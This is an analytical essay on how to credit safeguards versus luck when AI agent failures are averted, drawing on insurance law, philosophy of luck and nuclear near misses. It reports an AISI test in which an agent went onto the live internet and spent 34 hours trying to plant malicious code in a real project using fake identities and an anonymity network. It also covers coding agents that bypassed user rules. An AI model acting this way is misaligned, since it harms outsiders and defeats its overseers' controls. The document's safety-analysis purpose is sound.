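Physical evidence can prove the danger. In a case in the CMI Database, a collection of maritime judgments, a ship still had its propeller, but a damage report showed that the propeller had slipped about 250 mm down its shaft. The court held that this was a "real and substantial" danger, enough to support a claim unless the other side could rebut it.

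*Watson* closely resembles the harmless payment, in which the filter blocks money that the company owes to a genuine supplier. Suppose two companies share a payment account, and its manager freezes the account after the filter's alert, which costs one of them $3,000 in late fees. Under *Watson*, that company could not ask the other to share the fees, because there was no fraudster, but under *The Wordsworth* it could if the manager had good reason to suspect fraud.

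These two cases are useful to a safety investigator for different questions, and both answers are worth recording. *Watson* gives the right result on whether the freeze prevented anything, without the argument over variables that bogus prevention causes for the Halpern–Pearl definition. *The Wordsworth* is the better guide to whether the manager should do the same thing next time. If freezing the account is sensible whenever the filter raises this kind of alert, one false alarm is not a reason to stop doing it.

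### Losses with two sufficient causes

Insurers pay for a loss if its proximate cause is an event the policy covers. The proximate cause is the most effective cause, not necessarily the latest. In a doctoral thesis on marine insurance, Song argues that courts need settled rules for identifying the proximate cause and should not treat it as merely an open question of fact. The hardest cases involve overdetermination, where an insured event and an uninsured one would each have caused the loss alone.

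In *Orient-Express Hotels v Generali* (2010), the hurricanes of 2005 had damaged a New Orleans hotel, which closed, and devastated the city around it. The hotel's policy covered income lost because of damage to the building. Mr Justice Hamblen, in the English High Court, upheld an arbitration award that applied the but-for test. Even undamaged, the hotel would have had almost no guests because the city was devastated, so under that test the damage to the building had not caused the lost income. The owner could recover only under other parts of the policy, which covered loss of access and loss of the area's attraction and had lower limits.

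If a separate policy covered the damage to the city, its insurer could use the same reasoning to say that the hotel would have closed anyway because of its own damage. The owner would have paid for cover against both causes and could collect for neither. Likewise, neither of the two reviewers would get credit under the but-for test.

In *FCA v Arch* (2021), the UK Supreme Court overruled the earlier decision. The Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator, had brought the test case for businesses that closed during the COVID-19 pandemic. Some of their policies covered losses that followed a case of disease within a set distance, such as 25 miles. The insurers argued that the government would have imposed the same national restrictions without the local cases. But the same was true of every other area, so on this argument no area's cases had caused the restrictions, even though the government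 imposed them in response to all the cases together.

The court held instead that each case of the disease was an equally effective cause. It compared the cases to twenty people who push a bus over a cliff when thirteen or fourteen would have been enough. In the court's view, each person's push was a cause, even though no single push was necessary or sufficient. A business therefore had to prove only that its losses came from restrictions the government imposed in response to cases that included at least one inside the area.

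The court held that the damage to the hotel and the damage to the city were concurrent causes of the hotel's lost income. Both came from the same hurricanes, and the policy did not exclude losses from the damage to the city, so the insurer should have paid. Lord Hamblen, who had decided the earlier case, and Lord Leggatt, who had been one of its arbitrators, gave the leading judgment and concluded that their earlier decisions had been wrong.

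Under the reasoning in *FCA v Arch*, both reviewers caused the company to keep its $20,000, as long as the software waits for both decisions. Andreas and Günther's theory gives the same result. To be credited, a reviewer only has to show that their rejection was among those the system acted on.

The decision does not cover the filter with a backup. The hotel and the city were both actually damaged, and everyone at the bus was actually pushing, but the expired credential never blocked anything because the payment did not reach it. *FCA v Arch* also concerns what the parties to an insurance policy should be taken to have agreed, so an exclusion in the policy can change the result. If the hotel's policy had excluded losses from damage to the city, the owner could have lost the claim even after the 2021 ruling, though the causes would have been the same.

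### Deciding who pays and deciding what to trust

Courts shape these rules partly to influence how people behave. Marine insurers reimburse the expense of rescues that fail because they want captains to attempt them. An operator who counted every reimbursed emergency shutdown as a prevented fraud would therefore overestimate what its shutdowns achieve, just as the old underwriters would have overestimated their captains if they had believed the padded claims.

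A court also has to decide for one side, even when the evidence is thin, and it uses the burden of proof to do so. A safety investigator can instead report that nobody knows whether the fraudster's account was open. If the question matters enough, the investigator can test the filter again on similar invoices. Leebov could not run a test like that on his hillside.

The way courts prove danger applies to AI agents better than their rules on payment do. The evacuation order in Pittsburgh and the ports' demands for unpaid charges were good evidence because outsiders issued them at the time, before anyone had made a claim. The equivalents for a purchasing agent are the receiving bank's records and the payment system's record of when the credential expired. The filter's log is weaker evidence because it has the same entry for a forged invoice and a genuine one.

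Trust in a safeguard depends on how it performs over many events, but a court's finding covers only one, even when the evidence is good. Suppose one of the two reviewers rejects every payment without reading it. Under *FCA v Arch*, that reviewer was as much a cause of the company keeping its money as the colleague who spotted the forgery. The company could tell them apart only by checking how each handled genuine invoices.

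## Luck as a result that could easily have gone the other way

A court's finding, the but-for test and the Halpern–Pearl definition each apply to one event. A fourth view of averted failures is based on the runs that nearly happened instead. On this view, a harmless result was lucky, whatever stopped the harm this time, if harm would often follow when the episode is repeated with small changes, such as a reworded invoice, a busier server or a different reviewer on duty.

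Suppose three companies each receive a forged invoice for $20,000, and each keeps its money. The first has a filter that blocks every payee not on the approved list. The second has the same filter, but its payment system sends the money if the filter hasn't responded within half a second. The filter usually takes longer than that, but today it responded in time because the server wasn't busy. The third has no filter, but its bank account has never allowed transfers abroad, where the fraudster's account is, though nobody chose the account for that reason.

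Under the causal theories, the filter deserves full credit at the first two companies. The third company was lucky in the ordinary sense, because nobody designed the obstacle to stop forged invoices. Yet the second company is most likely to lose money next week. The next forgery won't be an exact copy of the last, so a company deciding whether to keep using its agent needs to know how well its protection works against varied forgeries. It can measure this by giving the agent a thousand similar invoices in a test system and counting the losses, much as Anthropic has re-run real incidents.

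### The modal account of luck

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard defends the best-known version of this idea in *The modal account of luck*. ("Modal" means having to do with what is possible or necessary.) Carter and Peterson, in *The Modal Account of Luck Revisited*, set out the standard version, which goes back to Pritchard's 2005 work. On this account, an event is lucky if it fails to happen in many of the possible worlds most like ours where the "relevant conditions" are the same. A lottery win is lucky because the winner would have lost if a few balls had fallen slightly differently.

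Pritchard prefers this account to the view that luck is a lack of control. Nobody controls whether the sun rises tomorrow, but its rising isn't lucky, because a world where it didn't rise would have to be very different from ours. The third company's escape counts as chance under the test of fortuity, which depends on what the company knew and controlled, but on Pritchard's account the escape is hardly lucky, as long as the bank's rule is stable.

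It is less clear how to measure fragility. In 2005 Pritchard required a lucky event to fail in at least half of the nearby possible worlds. *On luck and modality* gives the counterexample of Russian roulette, where a player who survives is lucky even though five of the six chambers are empty. Neil Levy lets the required share fall as the stakes rise. By 2014 Pritchard had switched to distance, so an event is luckier when the nearest world in which it fails is closer to ours. By that measure, losing a lottery is terribly unlucky, because the loser would have been rich if a few balls had fallen differently. The same problem arises with a filter that misses one forgery in a million because of a stray hardware fault. The world with the fault is very close to ours, so every successful block counts as a narrow escape.

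Carter and Peterson combine the two measures by considering how densely an event occurs among the worlds at each distance and giving closer worlds more weight. Yang argues that accounts of this kind reduce to probability. If Yang is right, that would help an operator, who can estimate how often a filter misses forgeries but cannot measure the distance between worlds.

A more serious objection is that the phrase "relevant conditions" doesn't settle which conditions to hold fixed. *On luck and modality* uses a story by Jennifer Lackey in which Sophie buries her treasure in the only spot on the northwest corner of an island where roses will grow. Vincent, who knows nothing about this, later digs there to plant a rose bush and finds the treasure. He was bound to find it if we hold fixed the soil, both people's love of roses and the depth of the hole, but he might easily have missed it if any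 of these can vary. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about every possible world and still disagree about whether Vincent was lucky, because they hold different conditions fixed.

The expired credential raises the same difficulty. If an investigator holds the expiry date fixed, the payment fails in every nearby world, so the company was not lucky. If the date can move by a day, the company loses its money in most nearby worlds, so it was lucky. Pritchard advises holding the salient features fixed, judged case by case, as long as they don't guarantee the result. *On luck and modality* replies that people disagree about which features are salient.

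The objection is a serious one against the account as a definition of luck, but it matters less to a company that has to make a decision. The company can hold fixed whatever it expects to be the same next month and vary the rest. It should then report what it held fixed along with the result, because "no losses in a thousand runs" means little if the credential was expired in all of them.

### The two bombs at Goldsboro

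In *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)*, the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas (2020) says that policy and military leaders have long acknowledged the role of luck in nuclear history, while scholars have failed to account for it, and that a "survivability bias" has shaped the scholarship. Everyone who studies the Cold War lives in a world that survived it, so they can easily read survival as proof of control. Pelopidas's idea of luck includes cases where only something independent of the controls, or even the failure of a control, prevented an explosion. This is closer to the ordinary sense of luck than to Pritchard's fragility.

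A 1961 accident shows how the two senses of luck differ. A B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two hydrogen bombs, each with a yield of about four megatons. *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) traces what happened to one of them. The twisting aircraft pulled out an arming pin that the crew would normally have pulled with a cord from the cockpit. As the bomb fell, its pressure switches operated, its parachute opened, its timer ran and its batteries came on. When it hit the ground, a crush switch sent the signal to fire. One switch, which the crew controlled from the cockpit, was still on "safe", and the bomb did not explode.

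In an internal film that Wellerstein describes, engineers at Sandia, the American weapons laboratory, say that some people could argue the Goldsboro bomb worked exactly as designed, and others that every switch but one had operated. They add that the same kind of switch had operated inadvertently in about 30 other incidents, and that the Goldsboro weapons were fortunately free of that fault. Arms Control Wonk (2013) reports that Parker Jones, a Sandia expert, counted three of the bomb's four safety devices as having failed. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, attributed the escape to "the failure of two wires to cross".

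Under the but-for test, the switch prevented the explosion, and it worked as a safeguard. Whether the result was also fragile depends on what we hold fixed. This switch was sound, so a rerun with it might well end the same way, but a rerun with another switch of the same type might not. We can't get a probability from the 30 incidents alone, because calculating a rate requires knowing how many such switches there were, how long they were in service and how many went through a crash.

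The second bomb is better evidence. According to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), the shock of the crash turned its switch to "armed" but also damaged the switch's contacts, which had to be intact for the bomb to detonate. The parachute had also failed, so the timer never started the high-voltage battery. The Archive concludes that this bomb was not close to detonation.

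The first bomb's safeguard worked, but the result could easily have gone the other way. The second bomb's safeguard failed, and broken parts prevented the explosion. An investigator who recorded only whether a designed control had worked would worry more about the second bomb, although the first came closer to exploding.

### How regulators score a close call at a reactor

Through its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has for decades estimated how easily events at nuclear plants could have ended worse. A precursor is an event that could have led to core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and starts to break down. For each precursor, analysts calculate the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance of core damage given what had already gone wrong.

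Analysts start with a model of the nuclear plant that sets out the sequences of failures that lead to core damage. They mark everything that failed in the real event as failed, while equipment that worked keeps its ordinary chance of failing. They then add up the probabilities of those sequences. If equipment was faulty but nothing happened that required it, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.

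An event counts as a precursor if the calculated probability of core damage is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. The thresholds are this low because core damage is so serious. This fits Levy's point about stakes, since a one-in-a-million chance of losing $20,000 would not be worth investigating.

In August 2020 a windstorm cut the Duane Arnold nuclear plant in Iowa off from the electricity grid. The reactor shut down, and diesel generators powered the cooling systems as designed. The NRC scored the event at 8 in 10,000, just below its threshold for a significant event. The score was above zero even though the generators worked, because one of them might not start in another storm.

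The NRC uses the same scale when an accident is averted by a part that wasn't designed to prevent it. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid. Only a thin stainless-steel lining, meant to resist corrosion rather than hold pressure, kept the coolant in. The NRC gave this and other faults at the plant a combined score of 6 in 1,000.

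The scoring method holds the failures fixed and lets the successes vary. This rule is deliberately pessimistic, since the failures might not happen next time either. In the purchasing agent's case, suppose the filter misses one forgery in 100, each human reviewer misses one in five, and the credential is expired on one day in 100. The agent's attempt to pay the fraudster is the failure, so it stays fixed.

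| Version | Calculation | Chance of losing $20,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filter alone | 0.01 | 1% |
| Filter with a backup | 0.01 × 0.99 | 0.99% |
| Two reviewers | 0.2 × 0.2 | 4% |
| Harmless payment | No fraud | 0% |
| Expired credential alone | 0.99 | 99% |

The filter with a backup, a hard case for the causal theories, is easy to score. Its backup is an expired credential, which barely changes the result because the credential is usually valid. The 4% chance of loss for the two reviewers assumes that their mistakes are independent. A forgery good enough to fool one would probably fool the other more than one time in five, which would make the chance of loss higher.

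These scores depend on the failure rates and on the list of sequences. Engineers have decades of failure records for pumps and diesel generators, but an operator may replace the model behind an agent every few months. An agent may also respond to a block by trying a route that isn't on the list.

### Four kinds of near miss in cybersecurity

Many organisations have no failure rates and need a simpler way to sort their close calls. *Close Calls in Cyberspace* (van Steen, Wolbers and Del-Real, 2026) proposes sorting them by whether a person or a system stopped the attack, and whether it did so through action or inaction.

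| Category | What stopped the attack | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human active | A person noticed it and stepped in | A bank employee queried a payment order that misspelled "foundation" |
| Human passive | A person did not do what the attacker needed | A busy employee believed a phishing email but forgot to reply |
| System active | A technical control detected it and responded | Antivirus software isolated a virus |
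| System passive | A system failed to behave as the attacker expected | Malware needed a software update that the target had not yet installed |

The payment filter is system active. The expired credential seems to be system passive, because the payment system refused the request without detecting any threat. Van Steen and colleagues say that organisations need to work out whether such an escape reflects useful variety in their systems or "merely temporary luck". They advise starting with the active kinds, because an action is easier to monitor and encourage than the absence of one. They would still include the passive kinds, because leaving them out would bias learning towards what is visible.

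An active intervention can be much less reliable than a passive obstacle. In the 2016 theft from Bangladesh's central bank, an alert person queried the misspelled payment order and prevented further losses of about $850–870 million. If the thieves had spelled one word correctly, that clue would not have been there. A passive obstacle such as an incompatible operating system will stop malware written for a different system every time, whether or not anyone chose that system for its security.

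The human passive category also mixes safeguards with luck. Van Steen and colleagues include in it an employee who refuses, under pressure, to skip a required second sign-off on a transfer. That employee is applying a safeguard, while the one who forgot the phishing email was just busy. The operator of an AI agent should keep the sign-off rule but should not count on people forgetting their email.

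### Reading a near miss as resilience or as vulnerability

People who learn of a close call often become more willing to take the same risk. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). Participants, including NASA staff, judged a fictional manager who had cut corners on an unmanned spacecraft. In one version, the mission succeeded without problems. In another, a design flaw caused a problem, but the craft survived because the sun happened to be in the right position. In a third, the flaw destroyed the mission. They rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the clean success, and lower after the failure, although the manager had made the same decisions each time.

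In a second experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm, knowing that driving had a 40% chance of disabling its wheels. Some of them also read that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged. About 75% of this group chose to drive, compared with about 13% of the others. Both groups knew the same odds, so the rover's record should not have mattered. With a 40% chance of damage in each storm, a rover would get through three in a row about 22% of the time by chance.

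An operator usually doesn't know the true odds, so a run of harmless results gives some information about them. If nobody knows how often a filter misses forgeries, a hundred successful blocks are a reason to think it doesn't miss many. Payments that failed because a credential had expired aren't evidence about the filter, even if there were a hundred of them.

In *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (2011), Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin found that people who read that a home had escaped damage in past storms were less likely to buy flood insurance. Near misses also affected decisions to evacuate, and that effect stayed strong when the researchers varied the stated probability of damage.

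*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), by the same three researchers, tested whether the description of a near miss mattered. A "resilient" near miss reads as a disaster that did not occur, such as storms that passed and left the house untouched. A "vulnerable" near miss reads as a disaster that almost happened, such as a storm in which a falling tree crushed a car. The resilient version made people less inclined to protect themselves, and the vulnerable version counteracted this effect. The pattern held for decisions about evacuating a home, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. The participants were responding to written scenarios, and people might behave differently with their own money or safety at stake.

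Investors also seem to see near misses as a sign of resilience. Van Steen and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Schuetz and others in which investors valued companies more highly after a ransomware near miss than after no attack. The higher valuation would be reasonable if a sound defence had stopped the attack, but not if the attack had failed because the attackers made a mistake.

The wording of an incident report can therefore change what a company does next. "Payment failed, no loss" encourages readers to see the system as resilient. An equally true report, "The agent sent a fraudster's payment request for $20,000, and it failed only because a credential had expired the night before," makes the vulnerability obvious.

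### The probability that a safeguard was necessary

The rate of harm with a filter in place shows how fragile the protection is, but not how much of it comes from the filter. Judea Pearl's "probability of necessity" addresses that question. *Answering Causal Queries at Layer 3 with DiscoSCMs* (2023) defines it as the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without a certain event, given that both did occur, and notes that the idea is common in lawsuits. For a filter and a harmless run, it is:

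*PN = P(harm if the filter had been off, given that the filter was on and no harm occurred)*

Suppose an operator tests the purchasing agent on many similar invoices and loses money in 30% of the runs without the filter and in none of the runs with it. Every run with the filter is harmless, so learning that a particular run was harmless doesn't change the probability that the filter was necessary in it, which is 30%. In the other 70% of cases, the agent would have behaved well or something else would have stopped it.

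Now suppose money is lost in 30% of runs without the filter and in 10% with it. These rates don't settle the answer, because nobody can run exactly the same episode both ways. The following two divisions of 100 invoices both fit the results.

| What would happen to the invoice | If the filter never causes a loss | If the filter causes every loss that occurs with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss only without the filter | 20 | 30 |
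| Loss either way | 10 | 0 |
| Loss only with the filter | 0 | 10 |
| No loss either way | 70 | 60 |

With the filter on, 90 of the 100 runs are harmless in both columns. The filter was necessary in 20 of them in the first column, which gives 20/90, or 0.22. In the second column it was necessary in 30 of them, which gives 0.33. The true value can be anywhere between the two. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper that dates from 2000, prove general limits of this kind. Write *s* for the share of harmless runs with the filter on and *t* for the share with it off. When the filter reduces harm, the limits are:

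*(s − t) / s ≤ PN ≤ min(s, 1 − t) / s*

Here *s* is 0.9 and *t* is 0.7, which gives the same 0.22 and 0.33.

The calculation assumes what Tian and Pearl call exogeneity, meaning that whether the filter was on was unrelated to how dangerous the run was. Switching the filter on and off at random would ensure this. A company that turns it off only for suppliers it trusts would see few losses without it and wrongly conclude that the filter is rarely necessary. The run being judged must also be typical of the test runs, with the same agent, tools and kind of invoice.

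Assuming monotonicity, which means that the filter never causes a loss that would not have happened without it, narrows the range to its lower end of 0.22. This assumption can fail for an agent, which might respond to a block by looking for another way to pay and find a company card with no filter on it. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) instead narrows the range by using whatever is known about the causal structure.

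All these figures are averages for someone who knows only that the filter was on and the run was harmless. More evidence about a particular run can move its probability to 1 or 0, because the probability of necessity is the but-for test with uncertainty added. If the operator learns that the filter blocked a payment to a confirmed fraudster, that the credential was valid and that nothing else would have stopped the payment, the probability is 1. If the credential had expired, it is 0, because the payment would have failed anyway.

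### When a safeguard causes a fragile success

A supporter of the causal theories can object that the fragility of the second company's filter doesn't change what it did today. It beat a deadline it usually misses and saved $20,000, however often it would fail on other days. Similarly, a fielder who makes an unexpected catch has still made it, and gets more credit because it was difficult. *An account of luck fortune and fate* (2026) bases its account of luck on the difference between skill-based and non-skill-based events, and applies this to athletic achievement. On such an account, a hard catch need not be luck just because the fielder would usually drop the ball.

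The fourth view works well for deciding whom to trust, because it distinguishes a reviewer who catches 99 forgeries in 100 from one who rarely catches any. The causal theories give both reviewers the same credit for a lone catch, and degrees of responsibility don't reflect the difference either.

But rates of harm can't replace the causal account, because an operator needs to know what prevented the harm to decide what to vary when repeating a test. An operator who knows that an expired credential stopped the payments would repeat the test with a valid one.

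A rate of harm doesn't show what to repair, either. If the second company reruns its agent and loses money in most runs, it learns that today's result was fragile, but it might respond by buying a stricter filter. The causal account of today's run points to a cheaper repair. The filter's answer was right but arrived barely in time, so the payment system should wait for it.

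## Whose safeguard counts: the UK AI Security Institute incident

A company can repair only the controls it owns, such as its own payment filter. In July 2026, agents that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing took action against real people and organisations. The most serious attempt failed because a stranger refused to go along with it. AISI had not designed that refusal or expected to need it, so it is unclear whether it should count as a safeguard or as luck.

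### The incident

AISI measures how well AI models carry out cyberattacks by setting them challenges on simulated networks. In this evaluation, it ran seven models on two such networks, 122 times in total. In 10 runs, an agent went beyond the test and acted on the live internet, and AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs according to *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

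AISI wanted to see the most that the models could do, so it had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. The agents therefore did not break out of a sealed environment. Open internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time, but Anthropic says it no longer is.

In the worst run, a Mythos 5 agent mistook an unrelated open-source project (one whose code anyone can read and propose changes to) for part of its task. It tried to get malicious code into the project and used fake identities to press for approval. The attempt lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026).

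The project's maintainer, who decides which changes go in, refused the code. A member of the public suspected other code from the agent and opened it in an isolated environment built to contain such code. Then, on the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and ended every run within an hour of the alert.

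AISI found that no real-world harm resulted, though a few actions had limited effects. It still said that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases, because this had depended on human vigilance, which might not stop a more capable agent.

### Who designed the control, and for what

A safeguard can belong to someone other than the operator. The project required a maintainer to approve code changes from strangers, and such rules exist partly to keep bad code out. The maintainer's review was therefore a safeguard, but it belonged to the project, not AISI.

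AISI had no arrangement with the maintainer, who had never agreed to protect anyone from AISI's tests. This weakens the case for crediting AISI with the maintainer's safeguard, though the case is still reasonable, because operators often rely on other people's controls. A company may choose a bank partly because the bank screens transfers, for example, but the company can ask how the screening works and move its money if the screening gets worse.

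AISI did rely on one outside control, Anthropic's alignment training (training to act as people intend). It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not seemed clear that models with this training needed that instruction. In the worst run, the training largely failed. It may not have failed completely, since Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* reports that some of the model's own guardrails held it back from more extensive hacking. A different safeguard, which AISI had not counted on, prevented the worst outcome.

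Deciding what a control is for is harder, because one control can serve several purposes. AISI's monitoring watched for unusual traffic leaving its systems, and nobody had built it to catch agents deceiving strangers. It flagged the agent for using an anonymity network to get around some restrictions on GitHub, the platform that hosts the project. Risky Bulletin notes that this traffic looked odd because the agents already had legitimate internet access. If the agent had used its ordinary connection, AISI might have taken much longer to notice.

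One test of a safeguard is whether letting the harm through would have been a fault in the control. A review that approves malicious code is faulty, but a payment credential that is still valid when a forged invoice arrives is not. By this test, the maintainer's review was a safeguard against malicious code. AISI's monitoring is a borderline case. For this kind of harm, its alarm was closer to luck, because missing the attack would have meant a gap in AISI's coverage, not a faulty monitor. AISI lists the lack of purpose-built monitoring among the factors behind the incident.

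The isolated environment passes the same test, since its purpose was to contain dangerous code. The code ran there, and the agent briefly had access to the environment, according to a diagram from AISI's technical report reproduced in Willison (2026). Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* reports that the agent obtained nothing and that AISI found no evidence that it got any further. But this person already suspected the code, and might never have opened it without a safe place to do so. In that case the environment fails the but-for test, because without it there would have been no danger.

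### The maintainer's refusal under the four views

| View | Verdict on the refusal | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| But-for test | It prevented the harm, if the alternative was approval and nothing else would have acted in time | The agent needed an approval to get its code in |
| Halpern–Pearl definition | It was a cause of the project staying safe | Nobody else actually removed the code, so an investigator can hold that fixed |
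| Fortuity | Chance for AISI, but not for the project | Only the project knew about and controlled the review |
| Fragility | Probably a lucky result | The agent was persistent, and a person had to see through it |

The but-for verdict depends on what the maintainer would have done instead of refusing. A proposed change has no effect on a project until someone accepts it, so the code would also have stayed out if the maintainer had never replied. The refusal made a difference only compared with approval. That is the more useful comparison, because the agent was seeking approval and, as Willison's diagram shows, also wrote to a second maintainer. But because silence would also have kept the code out, some of the credit belongs to the rule that nothing goes in without approval, whoever applies it.

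A public warning may also have helped the maintainer. The diagram shows someone warning that the change contained malware, and iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes this person as a separate GitHub user. If the maintainer would have approved the code without the warning, the warning and the refusal were both causes; otherwise, the warning was at most a backup. The difference matters to other projects because many have a maintainer but no bystander who would notice malware.

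Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, the refusal gets credit even if AISI and GitHub would soon have removed the code. They never removed it from the project, because it never got in. An investigator can hold fixed the fact that they didn't remove it and imagine that the code had been approved. Harm then follows, as long as somebody would have run the code.

The fortuity test gives different results for different parties. AISI left the outcome to chance, because it did not control the maintainer and did not foresee that an agent would approach one. The project controlled its own review, so it did not leave the outcome to chance if its maintainers rarely miss malicious code. Since both verdicts can be right, an incident report should state which party its verdict applies to.

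AISI judged the margin to be narrow, but nobody has measured how often maintainers would refuse code like this. There is better evidence about how often an agent would try. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, and Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of its runs. If reviewers caught nine in ten such attempts, a single attempt would have a 10% chance of succeeding, but the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeded would be 65%.

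AISI is right to be concerned about more capable agents, because they may get better at persuading reviewers. A network rule that keeps an agent off the open internet works no matter how persuasive the agent is.

### Was the shutdown a backup or too late?

AISI's shutdown came an hour after the alert, but the alert came on the last day of activity that had begun on 25 July. If the maintainer had approved the code, the relevant time would have been the gap between the approval and the first person running it.

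The answer also depends on which harm the investigator means. If the harm is malicious code entering the project, the shutdown could have been a backup only if it had come before the approval. If the harm is damage to people who use the software, the shutdown could have come later. But ending the agent's run doesn't remove code that a project has already accepted, so the shutdown would have protected users only if the code could do nothing without the agent directing it. Otherwise, the better candidate for a backup is the later clean-up, in which AISI and GitHub removed what the agents had left behind.

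The clean-up might have come in time because the project was small. In answers that Järviniemi and colleagues quote, Mythos 5 cited the low number of downloads as a sign that the project was fake. The researchers reject that inference but do not dispute that the downloads were few. If nobody had installed the new version before the clean-up, part of the reason would have been the project's obscurity, which nobody designed as a safeguard.

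The alarm might also never have gone off, because it depended on the agent using the anonymity network. If the agent turned to that network only after its first attempts had stalled, an early approval could have removed the reason for the suspicious traffic. The shutdown would then have been a backup only if the maintainer was slow or reluctant to approve the code. To settle this, an investigator would compare when the traffic began with when the agent first asked for approval, and then work out how soon a user would have run the code.

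An outside review could establish these facts. AISI operated the agents and Anthropic built the model, so each was partly assessing its own controls when it investigated. Both investigations focused on why the model misbehaved rather than what would have happened if the maintainer had said yes. In August, AISI said it intended to have METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and investigates incidents, conduct an independent review. Järviniemi and colleagues later reported that they were sharing the transcripts with METR. METR does not appear to have published its findings yet.

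### Could the agent have stopped itself?

Another possible backup was the agent changing course. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by recreating the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, using simulated tools with no internet connection. They edited the agent's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With all 16 included, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did in 3 of 25 runs.

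Even if the agent had given up the attack, that might not have prevented harm. Models that gave up in these reruns typically left their earlier actions against the maintainer in place. If the agent had submitted its malicious code change before giving up, the change would still have been waiting for the maintainer's approval.

In the 100 simulated challenges, neither Anthropic's Opus 5.5 nor OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ever tried to deliver malicious code, but their reasons appeared to differ. When Opus 5.5 held back, its reasoning mostly described the attack as harmful or outside the task, while GPT-5.5's reasoning mostly cited practical barriers. If those reasons are accurate, the developer's safeguard may explain Opus 5.5's restraint, while GPT-5.5's record depends on obstacles that could be missing next time.

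The researchers treat these stated reasons as only indicative. They also found that the newer Anthropic models were much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, so Opus 5.5 might behave worse when it doesn't suspect a test. Operators therefore have little basis for relying on a model's restraint in place of their own controls. AISI (2026) similarly wrote in October that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models in them behave as expected.

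### When users misjudge their own controls

Operators can also be wrong about controls they set up themselves. In *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, Yan (2026) reconstructed 30 episodes from public reports about three AI coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a user's behalf. In 17 episodes, the control worked as built, but the user could not see what it covered or which part of the agent enforced it. In only three, a control that the user had understood correctly failed. In five others, users treated a written instruction as if the software enforced it, and in the remaining five, they did not know that the agent or tool could do what it did.

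One of the 17 involved a user of Anthropic's Claude Code who kept safety rules in a project subfolder. The rules loaded only when the agent opened a file with one particular tool. The agent edited files with shell commands instead, so the rules never applied, and a corrupted file spread to the user's backups. One of the three broken controls was in Google's Gemini CLI, which listed a user's 14 rules against dangerous commands as active. The agent still twice deleted a branch (a separate line of work on the code).

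If the agent in the subfolder case had happened to edit the file correctly, the user would probably have kept trusting the rules, even though the rules had no effect on the edit. Under the fortuity test, the good outcome would be luck, as it is for a company that wrongly believes its payment filter is on.

The opposite mistake is to credit users with a safeguard that wasn't theirs. Some users of OpenAI's Codex Desktop gave the agent full access and turned off approval requests, but a hidden setting still blocked deletions they had authorised. Yan counts these episodes as failures, because the users wanted the files gone. If one of the deletions had been a mistake, the setting would have saved the files, but the safeguard would have been OpenAI's rather than the user's.

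Deleting the branch did less damage than it might have, because the user could restore it from a copy on another server. Yan recorded what each action could have caused separately from the damage it did, since damage may be low because of a strong later safeguard rather than because the action was safe. An operator could record both for its own incidents, along with who maintains the safeguard.

The figure of 17 in 30 does not show how common such misunderstandings are, because Yan chose well-documented cases, classified them alone and did not do a planned consistency check. Only three of the episodes had no documented damage, so most were not averted failures. Still, none of the reports described a user noticing the problem before the action began, and in 16 the user noticed only after the damage was done. An operator should therefore test what a control covers before relying on it. For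 the subfolder rules, this would have meant asking the agent to make a forbidden but harmless edit twice, once with the file tool and once with a shell command.

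## What agent logs record and what they omit

An operator can test a control before a run, but an investigator working afterwards has only the records made at the time. The payment filter's log entry is not enough, because the filter writes the same entry for a payment to a fraudster as for one to a genuine supplier. The investigator needs further records to apply any of the four views of prevention.

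### What a log must contain

| Record | View that most needs it | What goes wrong without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The attempt, with the payee and amount | All four | A filter that stopped ten frauds looks like one that never met any |
| The order in which controls acted | Halpern–Pearl definition | Nobody can tell whether the payment system refused the request or never received it |
| The state of controls the run never reached | But-for test | Nobody can tell whether the credential behind the filter was valid |
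| Why the run ended | But-for test, fragility | An agent that chose to stop looks like one that ran out of steps |
| What the operator knew before the run | Fortuity | A company that had tested its filter looks like one that had never checked it |

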